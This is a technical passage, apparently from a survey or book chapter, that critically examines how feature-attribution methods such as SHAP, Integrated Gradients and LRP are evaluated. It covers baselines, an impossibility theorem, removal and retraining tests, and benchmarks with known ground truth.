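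### Unused, irrelevant and zero

The rule about unused features covers only features that the model's function ignores, whether or not they are related to the target in the data. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some noise, and x₂ is the same noise measured separately. The best model of the signal is x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, then with a zero baseline x₁ gets a score of 5 and x₂ gets −2, although x₂ on its own is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls x₂ a suppressor variable, and lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that give such variables non-zero scores. These scores correctly describe how the model uses its inputs, and mislead only readers who take them as evidence that a suppressor variable is itself related to the signal.

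The converse of the rule also fails. Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP scores over their data and discard the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. Their data lie on a ring, but four points are enough to show how this happens.

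Let the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally common, and let f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). On all four points, f equals x₁. But the usual version of SHAP replaces absent features with values from other data points, so it also evaluates f at points like (1, 1), where f is −3. At (1, 0), adding x₁ first changes the average output from 0 to −1, while adding it after x₂ changes the output from 0 to 1. These changes average to zero, so x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets a score of 1. The same calculation gives x₁ a score of zero at the other three points.

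The fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score over the shuffled data justifies discarding the feature. In the example, shuffling produces the point (1, 1), where x₁ has a score of −2.

### A negative score for a feature that raises the output

Many readers take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Take the model f(x) = x² − x, with x = 1 and a baseline of −0.8. The output is 0 at the input and 1.44 at the baseline. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the score:

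f(1) − f(−0.8) = 0 − 1.44 = −1.44

But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x raises the output, which is 0.11 at x = 1.1. The function falls for most of the way from the baseline to the input, then rises.

A second model, g(x) = 0.8 − 0.8x, also gives 0 at the input and 1.44 at the baseline, so it has the same score of −1.44, but raising x lowers its output. Someone who knows only the output and the score can't tell which of the two models they have.

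*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". This is true, but only relative to the baseline. The score of −1.44 correctly shows that the output is lower at 1 than at −0.8, but it doesn't describe the slope at 1.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) turned this problem into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They treat the use of attribution scores as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether a model has some property near an input, for example whether a small increase in one feature raises the output. The user then decides yes or no from the scores, using any rule.

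In statistics, the sensitivity of such a test is the probability of a "yes" when the property is present, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when it is absent. Here both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can guarantee anything better:

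specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a function can change far from the input while staying the same nearby, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

The construction behind it extends the example of f and g, using models that add up one curve per feature. For these models, the axioms force the score of feature i to be the height of its curve at the input minus the curve's average height over the baseline. One curve can rise near the input and another can fall, with both at the same height at the input. Their shapes farther from the input can be chosen so that their average heights over the baseline are also equal. Both models then get the same scores, so any rule that uses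 the scores to detect a rising curve returns "yes" equally often for both. If it detects the rising curve 90% of the time, it also wrongly identifies the falling curve as rising 90% of the time.

This step also uses the rule about unused features. Without that rule, a method could give x₁ its gradient and assign the rest of the total to x₂. Such a method would be complete and linear, and it would reveal the slope for x₁. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy the rule, so they can't assign scores this way.

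The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It gives the exact slope at the input, but in a class of functions this rich, a function can reverse direction very close to the input. The slope therefore doesn't determine how a step of a given size will change the output.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem describes a worst case, which may be rare. How often a score has the wrong sign depends on the models and the baseline. For example, let f(x) = ax² + bx, with a and b drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and suppose the score explains the output at x = 1. The slope there is 2a + b. For a baseline c below 1, the score has the same sign as (1 + c)a + b.

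| Baseline | The score has the sign of | Sign differs from that of the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.8a + b | 1% |
| 0 | a + b | 10% |
| −0.8 | 0.2a + b | 29% |
| −1 | b | 35% |
| −3 | −2a + b | 70% |

The sign of an attribution score is a good guide to the slope if the baseline is close to the input, but it can be worse than a random guess if the baseline is distant. The usual baselines, such as a black image, tend to be distant because they are chosen to contain nothing from the input.

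Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that trained networks have the same problem. The experiments tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the output, and on recognizing spurious features. Both methods did about as well as random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that measure only the model's behavior near the input could do better on tabular data, but not on images.

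### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task exactly and then running the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. For f(x) = x² − x, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1.1 shows whether a small increase in x from 1 raises the output, without using a baseline.

One comparison isn't enough to tell whether a feature ever matters near a given input. Suppose changing the feature noticeably affects the output at 5% of the nearby points. The chance of missing this in n random comparisons is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 59 comparisons. If the effect occurs at only 1% of the points, the same confidence takes 299. The number of comparisons needed multiplies when thousands of pixels can change together.

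Direct queries also don't produce a general-purpose map, so someone who wants to see what a network might be relying on can't use them until they have a particular question.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem concerns inferring a feature's local effect from its contribution, and doesn't show that complete scores are wrong. Ancona and colleagues had already distinguished these two quantities in their investment example. Bilodeau and colleagues add that no way of reading the scores can support the inference unless the user knows something more about the model. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have made this inference, reading a score as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit.

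Sarpong and Commey also take the theorem to show that attribution methods must disagree, which is a different claim. In the one-feature example, every complete method gives −1.44, and the sign still misleads anyone interested in the slope. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is more relevant to disagreement. It proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when several models fit equally well.

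Scores without a local guarantee can still help someone find a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and found that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This made them suspect a fault, and they confirmed it by inspecting the architecture, which didn't properly combine the features of atoms with those of their neighbours.

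Later work extends the negative result beyond complete methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't restrict what such a function does at other points. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

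Attribution scores can be informative under some assumptions about the model. For example, suppose a function has the value 0 and the slope 1 at x = 1, and its slope never changes faster than 2 per unit of x. Its value at x = 1.1 must then lie between 0.09 and 0.11. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small, and that SHAP becomes informative when decision trees are shallow. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

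They conclude that without such assurances, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless, and they doubt that these explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong, because their definition measures what someone learns about the function as a whole. It therefore counts a gradient as uninformative even for a user who only wanted the slope at that point. Their standard is more relevant for an auditor who has to judge how a model treats other people.

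### Choosing a baseline

For f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, a complete score is positive if the baseline is between 0 and 1, zero if it is 0, and negative if it is below 0 or above 1. The axioms don't determine which baseline is right. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the network's output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the network's output for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, features of the microscope could appear in the map. Black images and images of pure noise both meet these requirements, but they can give different maps.

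Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much can depend on this choice. They trained a network on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate for a shift m, they changed only the biases of the first layer:

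new bias = old bias − w · m

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit. If each were a single neuron, the first might compute 2x + 1 and the second 2x + 3. A black pixel is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, so both neurons output 1. But gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 0 in the first network and −2 in the second.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline produced identical maps because the value for black shifted along with the digits. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead, again with compensating biases, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for both baselines. They also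 calculated a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, and the cat appeared in the maps from all three methods.

In the checkerboard experiment, the choice of baseline, rather than the formula, puts the checkerboard in the Integrated Gradients map. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists an axiom that shifting the input x and the baseline x′ by the same amount m, and adjusting the model to compensate, must leave the scores unchanged. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. The experiment shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern but kept the baseline uniform. This is equivalent to keeping the original digits and using an inverted checkerboard as the baseline, so the pattern appears in the map. Shifting the baseline can't correct gradient times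 input or LRP, because their formulas fix the reference value at zero.

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data to undo the shift, but acknowledge this wouldn't work for every transformation. They also point out that anyone would notice a cat in the attribution map of a digit, but a similar distortion in the attributions for a speech or text model could go unnoticed.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it is correct for scores to depend on the baseline, as long as researchers state which one they used. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to x₂, the only feature that changed, and both results are correct for the baseline used. This defence works when the baseline has a clear meaning, such as an applicant with no debts. It is weaker for text models, where the usual baseline is a list of zeros that doesn't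 correspond to any word.

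## Does deleting the highlighted features change the output?

The axioms apply to every network, so they can't show how well a set of scores fits one network on one input. A removal test checks this directly. The experimenter deletes the features in order of score, highest first, and plots the output after each deletion. A small area under the resulting curve means that the output fell quickly, which counts in favour of the ranking.

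A network needs a value for every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means replacing it with, for example, black, grey, a blur or random noise. Most disputes about removal tests concern this replacement.

### Pixel flipping

The earliest version, pixel flipping, reversed the values of black-and-white pixels one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scoring region, until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Their measure is the average fall in the output over L deletions, also averaged over the images:

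1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x after k deletions)], with k running from 0 to L

They compared LRP, the gradient, and deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. Deleting the features that LRP highlighted reduced the output most on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. All five researchers helped invent LRP, but they point out that the test doesn't use LRP's conservation rule.

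Ranking regions by gradient did worse than ranking them at random on one dataset, SUN397. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on a different collection of photographs. They also note that their test identifies regions that matter regardless of how they are changed, which a gradient doesn't measure.

### Insertion, sufficiency and a four-word review

*RISE* (2018) paired the deletion curve with an insertion curve, which starts from an image without the features and adds them back, highest score first. A larger area under the insertion curve is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes deletion as replacing pixels with a constant colour, and insertion as restoring the original pixels to a blurred copy. In one example from *RISE*, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification.

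For text, researchers often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In their simplest form, both use a single cut-off to select the top-scoring words. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls after deleting those words, and sufficiency is how far it falls after keeping only those words. A good ranking therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

These measures can favour different rankings when features interact. Suppose a classifier reads a film review that contains the words "dull", "boring", "long" and "sadly". Its logit for "negative" is the sum of 8 if the review contains "dull" or "boring" or both, 3 if it contains "long", and 1 if it contains "sadly", so the full review gets 12. Occlusion gives "dull" and "boring" a score of 0 each, because removing only one of them doesn't change the logit, and gives 3 to "long" and 1 to "sadly". SHAP gives the four words 4, 4, 3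 and 1.

| Order of the words | Logit during deletion | Average | Logit during insertion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP: dull, boring, long, sadly | 12, 12, 4, 1, 0 | 5.8 | 0, 8, 8, 11, 12 | 7.8 |
| Occlusion: long, sadly, dull, boring | 12, 9, 8, 8, 0 | 7.4 | 0, 3, 4, 12, 12 | 6.2 |
| dull, long, sadly, boring | 12, 12, 9, 8, 0 | 8.2 | 0, 8, 11, 12, 12 | 8.6 |

The occlusion ranking is misleading because it puts last the two words that together account for 8 of the 12 points. Both full curves show this, but a test that stops after one word can show the opposite. Deleting the top word lowers the logit by 3 under the occlusion ranking and by 0 under the SHAP ranking, so comprehensiveness favours occlusion. Keeping only the top word leaves 3 points under occlusion and 8 under SHAP, so sufficiency favours SHAP.

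No single word order is best on both the insertion and deletion curves. Once "dull" is present, adding "boring" doesn't change the output, so the best order for insertion puts "boring" last. But the best order for deletion has to remove both words early.

Removal tests thus measure whether the output changes when certain features are removed, which is the third of the four meanings of "use". They cover only the groups of features that the ranking produces, and only one kind of replacement. The results also depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, so the curves would be the same if SHAP had given "dull" a score of 400.

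The deletion and insertion curves also rank methods differently on real images. In experiments on ImageNet with ResNet-50, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports that Integrated Gradients did much better than Grad-CAM on deletion (an area of 0.065 against 0.139, where lower is better) but much worse on insertion (0.154 against 0.563, where higher is better). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that spread-out maps score better on insertion from a black image because they bring in helpful secondary information, while sharp maps score better on deletion. It recommends deletion, which keeps the images closer to the original photograph.

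### When the replacement does the damage

The deletion test soon produces images unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost a feature it relied on, or it may be reacting to the grey patches that replace the deleted features.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

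Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network after each round of deletion:

1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

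Deleting the pixels that a good attribution method highlights should make accuracy fall sharply. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also deleted pixels in two orders that don't depend on the network: at random and as ranked by an edge detector. They tested 18 versions of the attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, which meant training well over a thousand networks.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random deletion. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

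### The retrained network is a different network

Because ROAR retrains the network, it avoids the problem of unfamiliar images but no longer tests the network that the scores were meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information. In the film review, a network retrained without the word "dull" could rely on "boring" and lose no accuracy, even if the original network had used only "dull".

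To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, of which four carried a signal about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. A linear model that they didn't retrain got worse quickly. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until only the four informative features were left. They conclude that the test without retraining made a completely wrong ranking look correct.

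But the 12 features were relevant to the original model. All 16 features contained shared noise, so the model could use the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. They were suppressor variables, like x₂ in the model x₁ − x₂. Deleting them damages the original model, but a retrained model can find another way to cancel the noise. The test without retraining correctly identified what the model used, and ROAR where the data held information on the label. A poor ROAR result is therefore weak evidence that a map misdescribes the original network.

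Another problem is the amount of computation required. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three training runs for each combination, or 120 in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Grad-CAM and two of the researchers' own methods did well on it.

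### Replacing features with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, keep the original network and change the values that replace deleted features. They point out that setting features to zero creates artificial inputs, while filling gaps from neighbouring values can leave useful information behind. The shape of the gap can also reveal the class. For example, a retrained network could learn to recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

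Adversarial information masking "deletes" a feature by replacing its value with the one from an adversarial copy of the input. This copy has limited changes designed to make the network wrong, with their size chosen so that the full copy reduces accuracy to about chance. The method deletes features once from highest score to lowest and once in the reverse order, then measures the gap between the two accuracy curves as a share of the total possible fall in accuracy. A good map should produce a large gap.

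A random ranking should produce no gap, so Hsieh and colleagues used random rankings to test the replacements themselves:

| Input | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Brain recordings (EEG), time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |

Adversarial values did well on all three, but zeros were just as good on images and nearly as good on spectrograms.

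Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders of deletion ranked the attribution methods the same way. Replacing deleted features with adversarial values gave the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, though, the rank correlation was 0.49 with adversarial values and 0.76 with interpolation. With zeros it was −0.62, so methods that ranked high in one order tended to rank low in the other. They caution that high agreement doesn't prove a replacement is unbiased.

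The choice of replacement sometimes reversed the conclusion. On audio spectrograms, the plain signed gradient had a gap of only 0.003 with adversarial values, about the same as a random ranking. With interpolation, its gap was 0.657, the largest of any method.

The construction of the adversarial copy probably explains part of this. It moves each feature in whichever direction increases the network's error E. If every feature moves by the same small amount ε, the error rises by approximately

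ε · Σ |∂E/∂xᵢ|, summing over the replaced features

This sum depends on the absolute gradient, so a ranking that puts large negative gradients last will do badly. On spectrograms, taking absolute values raised the gradient's gap from 0.003 to 0.427. The test is therefore closer to a measure of sensitivity than of the effect of removing features. But the approximation doesn't fully explain the results, because on images the absolute gradient's gap was only 0.362, compared with 0.533 for Grad-CAM.

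### The same output by another route

A map can also do well on a removal test by making the network compute its answer differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* showed this by tuning maps directly to the insertion test. For each photograph, it adjusted a series of nested masks, each showing more of the image than the last, to make the logit as high as possible, then averaged the masks into one map. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the tuned maps had an insertion area of 0.849, while no existing method exceeded 0.566, but the tuned maps did worst of all on the deletion test.

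The researchers then looked for the channels behind the original prediction. Using the unmasked photograph, they switched off channels in the last convolutional block one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They kept those channels off and repeated the insertion test. The tuned maps kept 82% of their score, while the other methods' maps kept 38% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the other methods' drop.

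Even when the tuning started from a completely black image, it produced patterns that the network assigned to the requested class for 97.1% of the classes tried. The black image had no features to classify, so the network was responding to the mask itself.

These results show that a high insertion score can come from a computation the original image never triggered. A removal test can't detect this, because it records only outputs. The maps were made to exploit the metric, so the results don't show that ordinary methods get their scores in the same way. To prevent the exploit, the researchers blocked any step in the tuning that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version retained 42% of its score with the channels off, like the existing methods, and still had an insertion area of 0.590.

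The channel test has weaknesses too, since setting channels to zero can put the network in an internal state as unnatural as a photograph with a grey patch. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, the tuned maps retained 45% of their score, slightly less than the 47% for a version of LRP designed for transformers.

### Each metric has its own winner

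*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. It covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each. The table gives some of the ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. ROAD is a removal test that replaces the deleted pixels with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels.

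| Method | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Average of all 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 10 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 9.3 |
| LRP | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 12.5 |

LRP came first in Samek and colleagues' region perturbation test. It came fifteenth on the same test in LATEC, which used different networks, images and propagation rules. Integrated Gradients came fifth on insertion in LATEC, although it had the lowest insertion score of any method in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. One difference is that LATEC starts insertion from a blurred photograph rather than a black image.

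For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on its rank significantly better than random ranks would. On images, the metrics met this standard in only 44% of cases on average, and never for occlusion. One reason is that some metrics closely resemble the methods they evaluate. Occlusion covers large patches, so it does well when the test also deletes patches and badly when the test deletes a few pixels at a time. ROAD, which was developed to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs, correlates negatively with the tests that delete pixels in small steps.

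Klein and colleagues also tried adding SmoothGrad and VarGrad to the methods. Contrary to the ROAR experiments, they found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

They recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and the spread. The spread is useful because it shows that a method's rank depends on the test. The average is harder to interpret. Occlusion's average of 9.3 combines a third place and a fifteenth place on tests that change the image in different ways, and a user normally cares about one kind of change.

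### Scores that predict the change, on inputs the model knows

The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, deals with both problems by making the kind of change part of the claim. Its agreement condition also takes the size of the scores into account. For every intervention that the claim covers, it requires

|observed change in the logit − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

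where ξ is the tolerance. In the film review, occlusion correctly predicts that deleting "dull" alone changes nothing. For deleting "dull" and "boring" together, its scores add up to 0, but the logit falls by 8. SHAP predicts the fall of 8 correctly but wrongly predicts a fall of 4 for "dull" alone. With a tolerance of 1, occlusion is faithful for deleting single words and SHAP is not, while only SHAP is right about the pair.

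Under the validity condition, altered inputs should be familiar to the model. ROAR pursues this aim by training a new network after each deletion. Guide Labs, the company that proposed the definition, instead trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, on altered inputs. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. Masked words are therefore familiar to the model, so the same network can be used for both the explanation and the test. The test inputs still differ somewhat from the training inputs, because a removal test masks the highest-scoring words rather than random ones.

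The company computes its scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are states the model was trained on, though the company describes the whole path this way. The points in between are mixtures of the mask and word embeddings, which no training text contains. Masking words and measuring the change, as occlusion does, would satisfy the validity condition more directly.

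## Tests on networks whose reliance is known in advance

The results of removal tests depend on how the experimenter alters the inputs. Another kind of test controls the training data instead. Researchers build a dataset in which only certain features can predict the label, and train a network on it until it predicts well. The network must then be using those features, so researchers can check whether its attribution maps highlight them. They can't check an ordinary network's maps this way because they don't know which features it uses.

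### Making sure the network takes the bait

Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network relies on it alone. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network matched 97% of empty backgrounds to the right animal, so it had learned the shortcut. But in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on this dataset can also do well on the animals alone. A map that highlights the bird may therefore be correct.

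Zhou and colleagues change the image labels so that a network needs an added feature to predict them accurately. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the feature, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r is 0.5. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network that accurate must be using the watermark. It may also be using the watermark's absence, so in unmarked images they count the corner where the watermark would be as a correct place for an attribution method to highlight.

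They trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, using r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and nearly all of the attribution for these should fall on the altered region. The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. None consistently placed close to 100% of the attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so an even map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

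The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues took a set of beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Some researchers read a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, as attribution scores. In this network, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

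### Rules over several objects

A network may rely on a combination of objects rather than a single region such as a watermark. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognizes a baseball bat by the presence of a hitter and a glove. Their benchmark, SMERF, imitates such cases with black 64-by-64-pixel images that contain up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box.

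Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven rules. The two simple rules each depend on one object, such as "1 if the large box is present". The five complex rules each depend on several. One requires both boxes, and another depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't. To check that a network had learned its rule, they tested it on new images of every combination of objects that the rule covers. Many combinations differ by only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the output.

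They then measured the share of each map's attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. On the simple rules, most methods passed on average, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution did not. On the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP dropped further. Only one variant of LRP, on one complex rule, succeeded for every combination of objects that included both relevant and irrelevant ones.

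The methods also did worse when an image contained more objects, even when the extra objects had no effect on the output. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so users couldn't tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

The black background probably explains part of the difference between methods. If black pixels have the value zero, any method that multiplies by the input gives them a score of zero, so all its attribution falls on the objects. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation don't multiply by the input, so they can also assign attribution to the background. Kim and colleagues expected the plain background to favour the methods. When they used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even on the simple rules.

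### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, reached a more favourable conclusion, especially about LRP, which Samek helped invent. Their benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For these questions, the benchmark scores attributions against the outline of the object asked about.

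They scored each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that falls inside the outline. If the outline contains n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it.

| Method (simple questions, correct answers) | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
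| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On complex questions, such as comparisons between objects, LRP still had a mass accuracy of 0.82 under the strictest answer key.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same answer key, so these are the best results the methods could achieve. The settings matter a great deal for some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but 0.27 with the usual black one. The average colour is close to the grey of the background, so this baseline removes most of the background from the map, much as the black background does in SMERF. Arras and colleagues also chose among ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour scores, and the one that gave the best mass accuracy squared the scores, which exaggerates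 peaks. If the pixels of one region score 3 and those of an equally large region score 1, the first has 75% of the mass before squaring and 90% after it.

The ranking contradicts the randomization tests, in which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that those tests are too far removed from the prediction task. More likely, the two tests measure different things. The best version of LRP in their benchmark uses the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, and Sixt and Landgraf found that this rule's maps didn't visibly change when the rule was used to explain a wrong answer. A map can score well on CLEVR-XAI by highlighting the object that the question is about, whether or not the map depends on the answer.

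The ground truth is also less certain than SMERF's. The background carries no information, and a question about colour can only be answered from the object itself. But the network could use an object's shadow to identify its shape, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, and an attribution to the shadow would then be wrongly scored as an error.

### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

In all these tests, the experimenter knows what to look for and can check whether the map highlights it. Someone who doesn't already suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag has to notice the tag in the map and realize that it is a problem.

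Most methods do reasonably well at confirming a suspected shortcut if it is easy to see. In the test with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with a mask that covered only the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70. A second mask was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with it, but this weighting makes a high score weaker evidence.

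Maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with maps of the same image from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM between the two was 0.73 to 0.99, so the error was hard to detect from the maps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested discovery directly. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty class. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to pre-puberty, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any of the shortcuts and classes they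 tested. The table gives the SSIM for three comparisons:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

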